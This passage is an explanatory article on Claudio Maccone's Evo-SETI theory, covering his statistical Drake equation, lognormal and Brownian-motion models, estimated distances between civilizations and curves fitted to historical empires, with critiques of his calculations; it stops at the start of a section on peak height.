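# Claudio Maccone's Evo-SETI theory: lognormal curves for lifespans, evolution and extraterrestrial civilizations

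## What Evo-SETI tries to calculate and the mathematics it uses

Evo-SETI (short for "Evolution and SETI") is a mathematical theory of how life and civilizations develop, on Earth and possibly elsewhere. SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers mostly look for artificial radio signals. The Italian mathematician and space scientist Claudio Maccone (1948–2025) built the theory from about 2008 on. Its guiding question is how far a newly discovered exoplanet (a planet of another star) has progressed toward life like Earth's today, or beyond. In *Life Evolution Statistics (Evo-SETI) Collected in a New Book*, Maccone (2020) called this the central question of SETI. He asked the same about civilizations, and Maccone (2022) proposed a way to estimate how much more advanced than humans an alien civilization will be when astronomers detect the first hints of it.

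Earth is the only inhabited planet known, so it has to serve as the standard for any comparison. Maccone therefore set out to describe Earth's history in equations general enough to apply to other planets. He used lognormals, a family of probability curves, for almost everything: the number of civilizations in the Galaxy, the course of a single life or an empire, and the growth in the number of species.

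Maccone studied physics and mathematics in Turin and took a PhD at King's College London in 1980. From 1985 to the end of 2004 he worked for the Turin aerospace company Aeritalia, later Alenia Spazio, where he helped design space missions. He chaired the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics from 2012 to 2021 and died in Turin on 20 August 2025, as the academy records in *Dr. Claudio Maccone*. Many space scientists knew him better for two other causes: a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon, and FOCAL, a proposed mission that would use the Sun's gravity as a lens. The International Astronautical Federation's *In Memoriam* (2025) describes both.

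### The Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

The American astronomer Frank Drake wrote down his equation in 1961, while preparing the agenda for the first scientific meeting on SETI. It estimates N, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy whose signals could be detected, as a product of seven factors. Maccone uses this form:

N = Ns × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × fL

- Ns is the number of stars in the Galaxy.
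- fp is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets per planetary system that are suitable for life.
- fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life actually arises.
- fi is the fraction of inhabited planets on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of planets with intelligent life on which a communicating technical civilization develops.
- fL is the fraction of the planet's lifetime during which such a civilization exists.

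Drake's own version began with R*, the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year, and ended with L, the number of years a civilization releases detectable signals. The two versions agree if stars have always formed at the same rate. Ns is then R* multiplied by the age of the Galaxy, and fL is L divided by that age. If the Galaxy is 10 billion years old, a civilization that transmits for 10,000 years has an fL of one in a million. Other authors have added or regrouped factors, and Ćirković (2004), in *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI*, complained that the equation has no canonical form.

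The equation is simple to calculate, but its inputs are hard to estimate. The guesses Drake and his colleagues made in 1961 give an N of 20 with all the low values and 50 million with all the high ones. Most of that spread comes from L, for which they allowed anything between 1,000 and 100 million years. Astronomers have since learned a good deal about stars and planets, but estimates of the later factors remain "little better than guesses", as Maccone wrote in *SETI, Evolution and Human History Merged into a Mathematical Model* (2013). He objected that the traditional use of the equation always produced a single number with no range of uncertainty. Nobody has counted the stars in the Galaxy, he argued, so it makes more sense to enter 350 billion plus or minus 50 billion than exactly 350 billion, and to treat the other six factors in the same way.

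The Fermi paradox is that if N is large, some civilizations should have had ample time to spread or make themselves noticed, yet nobody has found any sign of one. Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, pointed out that the paradox and the Drake equation share the weakness of relying on average values for quantities that vary widely, such as the lifetime of a civilization's signals. To address this, Forgan simulated the Galaxy many times with randomly drawn properties, while Maccone, in the same year, looked for a formula.

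### The lognormal distribution

A positive quantity follows a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Such quantities tend to arise when many independent influences multiply one another, because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend toward the bell curve. The Drake equation is a product, which is why Maccone arrived at the lognormal. The probability density is

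f(n) = exp[−(ln n − μ)² / (2σ²)] / (n σ √(2π)), for n > 0,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln n. The curve rises from zero to a single peak and then falls away in a long tail to the right.

Because of this tail, the median, mean and mode differ. The median, with half the probability on each side, is e^μ. The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), and the mode, where the curve peaks, is e^(μ − σ²). If N has a median of 100 and σ is 1, the mean is about 165 and the mode is about 37.

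The mode lies below the median because the same probability is spread over a narrower range at lower values. N has about a 26% chance of falling between 50 and 100, and the same chance of falling between 100 and 200, because the two ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic scale and equally far from the median. But the lower range contains only 50 units and the upper one 100, so the curve is on average twice as high over the lower range. The mean lies above the median because large values raise an average more than equally likely small values lower it. A value of 1,000, ten times the median, is as likely as a value of 10, a tenth of it, but lies much further from the median.

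The gap widens quickly as σ grows:

| σ | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance that N exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78 | 100 | 113 | 40% |
| 1 | 37 | 100 | 165 | 31% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 100 | 739 | 16% |

In the last row, the mean is more than 700 civilizations and the mode is about two, although both come from the same curve. When the inputs are uncertain, a single figure for N therefore means little unless the source states whether it is the mean, median or mode.

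To model a life or a civilization, Maccone puts time on the horizontal axis instead of N and starts the curve at a date of birth b. He calls this curve a b-lognormal, which statisticians know as a three-parameter lognormal.

### Geometric Brownian motion

A lognormal describes uncertainty at one moment. To describe something that grows over time with random setbacks, Maccone borrowed geometric Brownian motion (GBM) from finance, where it serves as the standard simple model of a share price. In a GBM the logarithm of the quantity drifts steadily and jitters at random around that drift. The quantity itself therefore changes by random percentages, and it can never fall below zero. Its average follows an exponential curve:

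mean of N(t) = N₀ e^(rt),

where N₀ is the value at time zero and r is the growth rate. (Maccone writes μ for this rate as well, although it is not the μ of the lognormal above.)

Maccone used geometric Brownian motion (GBM) to model the number of civilizations in the Galaxy and the number of living species on Earth, which he assumed had risen from one to about 50 million in 3.5 billion years. He acknowledged that a smooth exponential misrepresents the fossil record, calling it a gross oversimplification. In a GBM, only the average of all possible histories has to be exponential, so mass extinctions can be treated as drops below that average in the actual history.

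The average of a geometric Brownian motion (GBM) can be far from any typical history. Suppose a population of 100 either grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% in each period, with equal chances. The average change is a gain of 5%, so the average population after 20 periods is 265. But one good period and one bad one together multiply the population by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the median population after 20 periods is only 35. A few very lucky runs pull up the average while most runs decline. There is also only one history, Earth's, from which to estimate the average. Maccone accepted this, writing in 2013 that the numerical details of the actual path are largely unknown and that the theory of such processes deals only with quantities like the mean and the standard deviation.

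At any fixed date, the possible values of a geometric Brownian motion (GBM) follow a lognormal distribution. Maccone says he recognized the link between the GBM and his distribution for the number of civilizations on 8 January 2012. He called the distribution "the picture" and the GBM "the movie". To match the two, he sets t = 1 and gives N₀ a particular value. Because he requires σ to be the same number in both formulas, setting t = 1 amounts to choosing a unit of time and carries no information about the history of the Galaxy.

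### Differential entropy

The third tool comes from information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Differential entropy measures how spread out a continuous probability curve f(x) is:

H = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx.

Dividing the result by ln 2 converts it to bits. In the simplest case, an event is equally likely at any moment within an eight-year window, and the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Halving the window to four years lowers the entropy to 2 bits, and each further halving removes one more bit. A narrow curve has low entropy, and a window shorter than one unit of time has negative entropy.

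The entropy of a single curve depends on the unit of time. Eight years are 96 months, and the same curve measured in months has an entropy of about 6.6 bits. The difference in entropy between two curves is the same in either unit, so going from eight years to four always removes exactly one bit. Any argument from differential entropy therefore has to rest on comparisons between curves on the same scale.

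Maccone had drawn b-lognormals for the major Western civilizations and found that the later ones were taller and narrower. Because Shannon's entropy measures disorganization, Maccone (2016), in *New Evo-SETI results about civilizations and molecular clock*, dropped the minus sign to get a measure of organization that gives narrower curves higher scores. EvoEntropy, his score for how evolved a species is, uses this reversed measure. It follows mathematically that a narrower curve has lower entropy, but Maccone also assumes, from his reading of history and biology, that a narrower curve belongs to a more evolved species or a more advanced civilization.

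### How the theory grew

Maccone began with the statistical Drake equation, which he presented in *The Statistical Drake Equation* (2008) at that year's International Astronautical Congress. *Acta Astronautica* published the full paper in 2010. In March 2010 the US Defense Intelligence Agency completed *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010) for a program on advanced aerospace weapons. The released copy has the author's name blacked out.

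Maccone brought biology into the theory in 2011 with *A Mathematical Model for Evolution and SETI*, published in a journal on the origins of life. In *Evolution and History in a New "Mathematical SETI" Model*, Maccone (2012) treated Darwinian evolution as part of SETI theory because the Drake factor fl concerns the planets on which life arises. His 724-page book *Mathematical SETI* appeared the same year.

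The main mathematical papers then appeared in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. The 2013 paper introduced GBM and fitted curves to eight historic civilizations, from ancient Greece to the United States. *Evolution and mass extinctions as lognormal stochastic processes* (Maccone, 2014) allowed the average to follow any curve, not just an exponential, with GBM as a special case. *New Evo-SETI results*, published online in 2016 and in the journal's 2017 volume, extended the work on civilizations and compared EvoEntropy with the molecular clock, the roughly steady rate at which genetic differences build up between lineages.

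Maccone returned to the question about exoplanets in *Evo-SETI SCALE to measure Life on Exoplanets* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2016) and *Evo-SETI: A Mathematical Tool for Cladistics, Evolution, and SETI* (*Life*, 2017). (Cladistics is the classification of species by common descent.) In *Life expectancy and life energy according to Evo-SETI theory* (2018), he redefined the curve for a life, using the lognormal only from birth to the peak. He had previously used it from birth to the onset of decline.

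Maccone's articles make up most of the 837-page book *Evo-SETI* (2020), which became available in February 2021. His last large project returned to the Drake equation. In *Astrobiology*, Mieli, Valli and Maccone (2023) split its seven factors into 49 levels. In *Mathematical Astrobiology*, Maccone (2024) presented the expanded equation to the International Astronautical Congress as a product of fifty factors. Mieli, Valli and Maccone also turned the work into a book for general readers, *The Living Galaxy* (2025).

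Institutional recognition came mainly from the International Academy of Astronautics, where Maccone held office. The Academy gave *Evo-SETI* its Basic Science Book Award in 2022, according to its *Awards* page, and had honored his books on the Sun as a gravitational lens in 1999 and 2018. These prizes go to books by the Academy's own members. The 2022 award is good evidence of Maccone's standing among his colleagues, but much weaker evidence that the theory is correct. The Academy also sponsors *Acta Astronautica*, which the publisher's page describes as the Academy's official journal. Elsevier publishes it under the auspices of the Academy's publications committee, according to the Academy's *IAA Acta Astronautica Journal*. The theory has also appeared in journals outside the Academy, including the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, which Cambridge University Press publishes.

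Evo-SETI involves three calculations. The first turns ranges for the Drake factors into a probability distribution for N. The second fits a curve to a few dates from a life or a civilization. The third uses the entropy of such curves to measure evolution in bits.

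## Estimating the number of civilizations as a probability distribution

Maccone's statistical Drake equation takes a mean and a standard deviation for each of the seven factors and turns them into a lognormal curve for N. His report for the Defense Intelligence Agency sets out the calculation in full. It has four steps:

1. Treat each factor as a uniform random variable, which means that every value between a lower limit a and an upper limit b is equally likely. A factor with mean m and standard deviation s runs from a = m − √3 s to b = m + √3 s.
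2. Take logarithms, so that the product becomes a sum: ln N = ln Ns + ln fp + ln ne + ln fl + ln fi + ln fc + ln fL.
3. Work out the mean and variance of each logarithm. For a uniform factor the mean is [b(ln b − 1) − a(ln a − 1)] / (b − a), and the variance is 1 − ab(ln b − ln a)² / (b − a)².
4. Add the seven means to get μ, and the seven variances to get σ².

Under the central limit theorem, sums of many independent terms tend toward a normal distribution, whatever distribution each term has, as long as no small group of terms dominates the total. If seven terms are enough, ln N is roughly normal and N is roughly lognormal.

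Maccone chose uniform distributions because they have the highest Shannon entropy of any distribution over a given finite range, and so seem to require the fewest assumptions. But if a factor is uniformly distributed, its logarithm is not. A factor that is uniform between 0 and 2 has a 95% chance of exceeding 0.1, which is a strong claim about a quantity whose order of magnitude nobody knows. To express that kind of ignorance, researchers often make the logarithm uniform instead, so that each power of ten gets the same weight.

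### Maccone's worked example

The table gives Maccone's inputs, the ranges that follow from them, and the share of the variance of ln N that each factor contributes.

| Factor | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ns | 350 billion | 1 billion | 348.3–351.7 billion | under 0.1% |
| fp | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33–0.67 | 2% |
| ne | 1 | 0.58 | 0–2 | 52% |
| fl | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33–0.67 | 2% |
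| fi | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03–0.37 | 22% |
| fc | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03–0.37 | 22% |
| fL | 1 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 0.83–1.17 in a million | 0.5% |

Maccone set the upper limit of ne at 2 because the solar system has one Earth-type planet, or two if Mars counts. He called the values of the last four factors arbitrary and said that only the mathematics mattered.

The product of the seven means is 3,500, the classical Drake estimate. The four steps give μ = 7.46 and σ² = 1.94. The resulting lognormal has a mode of 250, a median of 1,740, a mean of 4,590 and a standard deviation of 11,195. Maccone regarded the mean as the important figure. Because 4,590 is higher than 3,500, he concluded that the statistical treatment increases the hope of finding a civilization. He also called the large standard deviation good news.

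Later authors cited these illustrative numbers as if they were estimates. De Visscher (2020) wrote in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* that Maccone had found the number of civilizations to be in the thousands. In *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011) listed Maccone among their sources for "more recent estimations" and used a rate of 0.07 new civilizations per year. Maccone's four fractions and ne multiply to 0.01, so that rate corresponds to seven new stars a year.

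### Checking the result

The mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means, whatever their distributions. The mean of N must therefore be 3,500. The extra 1,090 civilizations are an error of the lognormal approximation, not evidence that civilizations are more common.

Earlier in the same paper, before turning to the central limit theorem, Maccone computed the distribution of N numerically and got the correct answer, a mean of 3,499.9988 and a standard deviation of 3,953. He took the match with 3,500 as proof that the theory was mathematically sound. He then plotted the numerical curve against the lognormal, judged the two almost identical above N = 1,500, and did not use the numerical version again. The paper's abstract even states that the mean of the lognormal is the ordinary N of the Drake equation.

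The two curves differ most in their tails, which a graph of the central part hardly shows:

| | Lognormal fit | Exact result from the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 4,590 | 3,500 |
| Standard deviation of N | 11,195 | 3,953 |
| Largest possible N | no limit | about 52,000 |
| Chance that N is below 1 | about 1 in 24 million | about 1 in 2,800 |

Less than 1% of the lognormal's probability lies above 52,000 civilizations, but that part adds about 675 to the mean. The fit understates the chance of an empty Galaxy by a factor of several thousand.

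Most of the error in the mean comes from ne. This factor is uniform between 0 and 2, so its mean is 1, but a lognormal matched to the mean and variance of its logarithm has a mean of 1.21. The factors ne, fi and fc together account for 95% of the variance, so the central limit theorem is in effect applied to three terms.

Maccone's remedy was his "Data Enrichment Principle", which holds that adding factors improves the equation because the sum of their logarithms comes closer to a bell curve. This improves the fit in the middle of the distribution, but the errors in the mean multiply. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an example with nine independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 0.2, that together give the chance of a civilization arising at a star. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilizations is 100. Maccone's formulas would give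 569, because each of the nine factors inflates the mean by 21%.

An exact numerical calculation avoids the problem. Any desktop computer can draw random values for the seven factors and multiply them a million times.

### The distance to the nearest civilization

Maccone also converted N into a distance. He assumed that civilizations are equally spaced, which he himself called a "crazy assumption", and gave each one a sphere with an equal share of the Galaxy's volume. For a disc of radius R and thickness h, the distance between neighbors is then

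D = C / N^(1/3), with C = (6R²h)^(1/3).

If N is lognormal, D is too, because ln D equals ln C minus a third of ln N. Maccone described the distribution of D as apparently unknown before, and the physicist Paul Davies suggested calling it the "Maccone distribution". It is an ordinary lognormal whose σ is a third of that for N. In the worked example, D has a mode of 1,933 light years, a mean of 2,670 and a standard deviation of 1,309, with a 75% chance of lying between 1,361 and 3,979.

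Maccone's figures are inconsistent. He gives R as 50,000 light years, h as 16,000 and C as 28,845, but those dimensions make C about 62,100. His value of C corresponds to a thickness of 1,600 light years, which is closer than 16,000 to the 3,260 light years in Prantzos (2020), *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*. The error is therefore probably in the stated thickness and not in the distances. If 16,000 were right, every distance would be a little more than twice as large.

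The cube-root formula also fails when civilizations are few. Prantzos pointed out that their spacing then exceeds the thickness of the disc, which requires a different formula. For a disc 1,600 light years thick, this happens below about 5,900 civilizations, so the cube-root formula does not apply to Maccone's own example. For N = 10 it gives 13,400 light years, whereas dividing a flat disc into ten equal circles gives 31,600. For N = 1 Maccone obtained 28,845 light years, about the distance to the center of the Galaxy, and took this as a hint to search there. But his N includes humanity, so N = 1 would mean there is no other civilization in the Galaxy to find.

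Maccone's assumption of equal spacing also affects the estimated distance to the nearest civilization. Sandberg and colleagues used a formula for civilizations scattered at random. In a large volume with random scatter, the nearest neighbor is on average only 45% as far away as Maccone's spacing, because some neighbors are close by chance. *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically* also mentions that the habitable part of the Galaxy may be a ring much smaller than the whole disc, which would complicate the estimate further.

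### From seven factors to 49

Maccone (2010), in *The Statistical Fermi Paradox*, applied the same method to habitable planets. He replaced the ten requirements that Stephen Dole had listed in *Habitable Planets for Man* (1964) with ten random variables, each with a standard deviation of 10%. This gave about 100 million habitable planets in the Galaxy, plus or minus 200 million, with an average spacing of 88 light years. (The 10% must mean ten percentage points, since a tenth of each mean would give a spread of only about 32 million.) Maccone compared this with about 10,000 civilizations some 2,000 light years apart, or one civilization for every 10,000 habitable planets. He also modeled the time needed to colonize a planet with a lognormal distribution, and derived from it the time needed to colonize the whole Galaxy.

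The largest application is a 2023 paper by Mieli, Valli and Maccone in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. They divided the Drake equation into 49 levels because its seven original factors have very wide or unknown ranges, and because the central limit theorem should work better with more factors.

They first redefined several factors. Ns counts only stars of spectral classes K, G and F in the Galaxy's disc. It excludes red dwarfs, because of their violent flares and because their habitable planets always keep the same face toward the star, and the crowded central bulge, because of its supernovae. They took the number of planets in habitable zones directly from observations. They divided the next factor, the fraction of those planets that remain stable over 7 billion years, into nine steps, each with a minimum and a maximum.

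The paper separates steps whose chance of success grows with time ("phases") from steps whose chance of survival falls with time ("challenges"). Finding the way out of a maze is a phase, and standing on a rope bridge is a challenge. If a planet has a 90% chance of surviving a hazard in each period, its chance of surviving ten periods is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The final count uses the Kardashev scale, which rates civilizations by the energy they can use. *Astrobiology* estimates that there are three "static" civilizations below level 1.4, including humanity, and 2,000 "potentially dynamic" ones above it that could travel around the Galaxy.

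Results are converted back into a range by taking the mean plus or minus √3 standard deviations, which gives the limits of a uniform distribution. But a lognormal has no maximum, and this formula's lower limit becomes negative when the standard deviation exceeds 58% of the mean.

A more basic difficulty is that dividing a factor into smaller ones can make an estimate more precise without any new information. Suppose biologists know only that the chance of life arising on a suitable planet lies between 1 in 10 billion and 1, with each power of ten equally likely. There is then a 20% chance that it is below 1 in 100 million. If the origin of life is instead divided into ten steps, each with a chance between 0.1 and 1 on the same logarithmic scale, the overall range is unchanged. But if the steps are independent, high and low values tend to cancel out, and the chance of a value below 1 in 100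 million falls to 0.03%. If one unknown circumstance makes all ten steps equally easy or equally hard, the values do not cancel out and the chance remains 20%.

More steps do help when each has its own evidence. That is plausible for some of the astronomical steps, which the 2023 paper describes as largely independent. The paper acknowledges that this does not hold for the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence or the duration of civilizations, which are the least known parts of the equation.

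Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, cite with approval Maccone's argument that N must be lognormal if its many factors are independent, even when nobody knows the distribution of any single factor. But they take the opposite approach and reduce the Drake equation to two quantities, the rate at which civilizations appear and how long they last. This avoids having to decide how many steps lead to a civilization, or whether the steps are independent.

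### Wider ranges and an empty Galaxy

The form of the curve matters less than the input ranges. In his example, Maccone assumes that civilizations last between about 8,300 and 11,700 years and that life arises on a third to two thirds of suitable planets. Sandberg and colleagues let the lifetime vary from 100 years to 10 billion years.

The first of their two estimates randomly combined published values for each Drake factor. The resulting N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and it was below 1 in 30% of cases. Despite the high mean, the published guesses therefore left a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the Galaxy.

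For the second estimate, they judged the scientific uncertainty themselves. The decisive factor was the probability that life originates on a planet, which depends on the rate of the required chemical event per unit volume, the volume of suitable material, and the time available. They put the uncertainty in time at about three powers of ten and in volume at 20 or more. The rate is far more uncertain, because the chance of assembling a long molecule at random shrinks exponentially with its length. Overall, they assumed an uncertainty of 200 powers of ten. This gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

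The second estimate depends heavily on its range of 200 powers of ten. De Visscher narrowed that range, a choice he called pragmatic, arguing that probabilities are untestable if they are so small that they require a universe far larger than the observable one. His N still spanned nearly 20 powers of ten, with a median of 0.46 biological civilizations in the Galaxy. When he raised their median lifetime from a thousand years to a million, the median of N rose to 68.

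These calculations support Maccone's original complaint that a single number for N hides the uncertainty, but they also show that his own example hid most of it.

### Civilizations that appear and disappear

Critics had long objected that the Drake equation takes no account of time. Glade and colleagues called Maccone's version an important result but found the same gap in it. In their model, civilizations appear at random at a constant average rate, and each lasts for a random time. The number of existing civilizations comes to follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. Its mean is the rate of appearance multiplied by the average lifetime, which is the ordinary Drake equation.

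In *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021), Kipping obtained the same result for civilizations that face a constant risk of collapse. He argued that Maccone's lognormal describes the average rate at which civilizations emerge rather than N itself. Kipping and Lewis later described the lognormal as a distribution of belief about the average number.

If the average were known to be exactly 3,500, chance births and deaths of civilizations would make the actual number vary with a standard deviation of only about 59, the square root of 3,500. The standard deviation of 3,953 in Maccone's numerical calculation therefore comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the factors. Better measurements could reduce that uncertainty, but not the chance fluctuations.

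Maccone himself accounted for change over time by modeling the number of civilizations as a geometric Brownian motion, N(t). In *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically* he assumed a positive growth rate "to be optimistic", reasoning that civilizations advance technologically. He treated asteroid impacts, supernovae and nuclear wars as temporary setbacks.

The match with the static equation at t = 1 is weak. It requires a starting value N₀ of e^(σ²/2), although Maccone defined N₀ as the number of civilizations now. In the worked example, the present number is then 2.6 and the average reaches 4,590 only after one unit of time, whereas the static equation gives 4,590 as the present average.

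The process also doesn't model births and deaths separately. It changes the whole population by random percentages, so the population can never start from zero, and a million civilizations fluctuate by the same percentages as ten. With independent births and deaths, percentage fluctuations shrink as the population grows. The average number of civilizations grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds the number of stars.

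Kipping and Lewis addressed this last problem, which they also found in Kipping's earlier model, by limiting the number of places a civilization can occupy. If x is the birth rate per place divided by the death rate, the occupied fraction in equilibrium is x / (1 + x). When x could have almost any order of magnitude, this fraction is probably close to 0 or close to 1. A nearly full Galaxy seems to conflict with observation, so hopes for SETI depend on x falling within a narrow range. The argument assumes that x has no firm lower limit, and Kipping and Lewis accept that such a limit would weaken it.

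### Using evidence to narrow N

Recent work examines which observations can rule out some values of N. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) rejects the equilibrium methods that physicists use for gases, because civilizations across the Galaxy do not interact or reach equilibrium. It instead uses Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in.

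Civiletti (2025), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI*, used the lack of detected signals to limit the number of transmitting civilizations. In his simplified model of the Galaxy, if one new civilization appears each year and transmits for about 630 years, astronomers have a 99% chance of detecting at least one signal. Since they have detected none, the model implies that the Galaxy is unlikely to have more than about a thousand transmitting civilizations. This limit is much too strict for now, because the model counts every signal passing Earth as a detection and real searches come nowhere near that.

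Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, used humanity's existence to set a lower limit on n, the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe. The chance of at least one civilization is 1 − e^(−n), which is below 5% when n is below 0.051, so they excluded those values. When they repeated Sandberg and colleagues' second calculation with this limit, the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe fell from 26% to 2.4%.

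Kipping and Lewis reject this use of humanity's existence. They argue that observers can only find themselves where a civilization arose, so humanity's existence is no evidence of how often civilizations arise. Baak and Snoek reply that a run of heads is evidence against a fair coin even after the tosses are over. But people can also see a coin land tails, while nobody can see a universe without observers. Kipping and Lewis add that the universe probably extends far beyond the observable part, so most regions the size of the observable universe could be empty. The dispute matters less for the Drake equation, which covers the Galaxy. There, the limit lowers the chance that humanity is alone from 48% to 32%.

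## Fitting a curve to a life or a civilization

Maccone used the b-lognormal to describe any life, whether that of a cell, a person, an empire or an extraterrestrial civilization. The curve starts from zero at birth, rises to a peak and declines. Its height stands for vigor or, in a civilization, for how advanced it is. The equation is that of the lognormal, with the time since birth in place of n:

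f(t) = exp[−(ln(t − b) − μ)² / (2σ²)] / ((t − b) σ √(2π)), for t > b.

The shape of a life's curve depends on σ, and the length of the life depends mostly on μ. If every stage lasts twice as long, μ rises by ln 2 (about 0.69) and σ stays the same.

Maccone chose this curve mainly because civilizations also rise, peak and decline. To support the choice, he cited the theorem that the product of two independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal. But that theorem is about random quantities, and is no reason to expect an empire's power to follow a lognormal curve over time.

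### The five dates

*SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically* defines five dates on the curve:

- Birth, b, is where the curve starts.
- Adolescence, a, is where it rises most steeply: a = b + exp(μ − 3σ²/2 − σ√(σ² + 4)/2).
- The peak, p, is its highest point: p = b + e^(μ − σ²). The height there is P = e^(σ²/2 − μ) / (σ√(2π)).
- Senility, s, is where it falls most steeply: s = b + exp(μ − 3σ²/2 + σ√(σ² + 4)/2).
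- Death, d, is where the life ends: d = b + (s − b)(σ + √(σ² + 4))² / 4.

A lognormal never returns to zero, so it would describe a life without end. Maccone therefore used the curve only up to the senility point. From there he drew the curve's tangent, which reaches the time axis at the date of death.

The endless curve encloses an area of 1, as every probability distribution must. Shortening it reduces the area, to about 0.77 for ancient Greece. Maccone derived a correction factor for this but did not apply it to his published peak heights.

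### From three dates to a curve

Historians can often say when a civilization began and ended, and sometimes when its decline set in. Maccone's "history formulae" turn these three dates into a curve:

σ = (d − s) / √((d − b)(s − b))

μ = ln(s − b) + (d − s)(b + d − 2s) / ((d − b)(s − b))

For ancient Greece, he took the spread of Greek settlements along the Mediterranean coast in 600 BC as the birth, the death of Alexander the Great in 323 BC as senility, and the death of Cleopatra in 30 BC as the end. Senility then comes 277 years after birth and death 570 years after birth, with a decline of 293 years. The calculation runs as follows:

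- σ = 293 / √(570 × 277) = 0.737
- μ = ln 277 + (293 × 16) / (570 × 277) = 5.654
- p = −600 + e^(5.654 − 0.544) = −434, or 434 BC
- P = 0.00249 per year

The peak falls in the Athens of Pericles, and Maccone regarded such matches as support for the model. The match is a weak test, because the formulas always put the peak at least 37% of the way from birth to senility. For Greece that means between 498 and 323 BC, which covers almost all of classical Greek history.

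The same restriction is a problem for Spain's curve. With Maccone's dates for birth (1492) and senility (1805), no death date can put the peak before 1607. The death date he uses, 1898, puts it in 1741, long after the Spanish Golden Age.

### Eight Western civilizations

The table gives the dates Maccone presented in a lecture and the peaks he calculated (*Evolution of Life on Exoplanets and SETI*, 2016).

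| Civilization | Birth | Senility | Death | Peak | Lifetime in years | Peak height per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 600 BC | 323 BC | 30 BC | 434 BC | 570 | 0.00249 |
| Rome | 753 BC | AD 235 | AD 476 | AD 59 | 1,229 | 0.00219 |
| Renaissance Italy | 1250 | 1564 | 1660 | 1450 | 410 | 0.00467 |
| Portugal | 1419 | 1822 | 1999 | 1716 | 580 | 0.00343 |
| Spain | 1492 | 1805 | 1898 | 1741 | 406 | 0.00594 |
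| France | 1524 | 1815 | 1962 | 1732 | 438 | 0.00428 |
| Britain | 1588 | 1914 | 1973 | 1868 | 385 | 0.00845 |
| United States | 1898 | 2001 | 2050 | 1973 | 152 | 0.0126 |

The Italian row is inconsistent. A senility date of 1564 gives a peak in 1498 and a height of 0.0058, but the printed peak and height fit a senility date of 1527, the year of the Sack of Rome.

Maccone read the peak height as "how civilized that civilization was at its peak". He then drew exponential curves through pairs of peaks. The curve from Greece to Britain grows by 0.053% a year and the one from Greece to the United States by 0.069%. He had named this pattern the "Exponential Envelope Law" in 2012, and thought it seemed to be universal and to apply to extraterrestrials too.

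An exponential has two adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through any two positive peaks. Only the other six civilizations can test the Greece-to-Britain curve, and they fit it poorly. Rome, Italy, Portugal, Spain and France lie between 25% and 56% below it, and the United States lies 42% above it.

### Placing the Aztecs

Maccone wanted a historical example of two civilizations meeting across a wide technological gap, as humans and extraterrestrials might. He chose the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which began in 1519, and he attributed the Aztec defeat to a psychological breakdown in the face of superior technology. (Historians also point to smallpox and to the many thousands of Indigenous allies who fought alongside Cortés.)

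He measured the gap by the wheel. The Aztecs had no wheeled vehicles, although wheeled toys existed in the region, so he assumed that they were about to invent them. Europe and western Asia had wheeled vehicles by about 3500 BC, 5,019 years before Cortés arrived by Maccone's count. The construction then has four steps:

1. The Aztec expansion began in 1325, 194 years before 1519. A "virtual Aztec" curve therefore starts in 3694 BC and peaks 194 years later, in 3500 BC.
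2. An exponential through the Greek and Spanish peaks, extended back to 3500 BC, gives this curve a peak height of 0.00073.
3. Maccone solved for σ and μ approximately and got 1.103 and 6.484.
4. He moved the curve forward by 5,019 years, so that it peaks in 1519.

He compared the result with the height of the Greece-to-Spain exponential in 1519 and put the Aztecs at 18.7% of the Spanish level.

Most of the precision in that figure is spurious. Maccone's approximation in step 3 produces a peak of 0.00102, 39% higher than his target. A numerical solution gives σ = 1.265 and an Aztec level of 13.4%. The choice of exponential changes the Aztec level even more. The Greece-to-Britain curve gives 7%, and the Greece-to-United States curve gives 3%.

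Both values of σ also break a rule that Maccone proposed in the same paper. He had found σ below 1 for all eight Western civilizations and suspected that this was a law of nature. When σ = 1, the decline lasts 1.618 times as long as the whole life before it. Because 1.618 is the golden ratio, he called curves with σ = 1 "golden b-lognormals".

Spain's own b-lognormal gives the opposite result to the one Maccone reported. The Spanish Empire was only 27 years old in 1519, when its curve was still practically zero, far below the Aztec one. Maccone avoided this by reading Spain's level from the exponential instead. The wheel is also a doubtful measure of overall technology, since Mesoamerica had no large animals to pull a cart.

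### What the peak height measures

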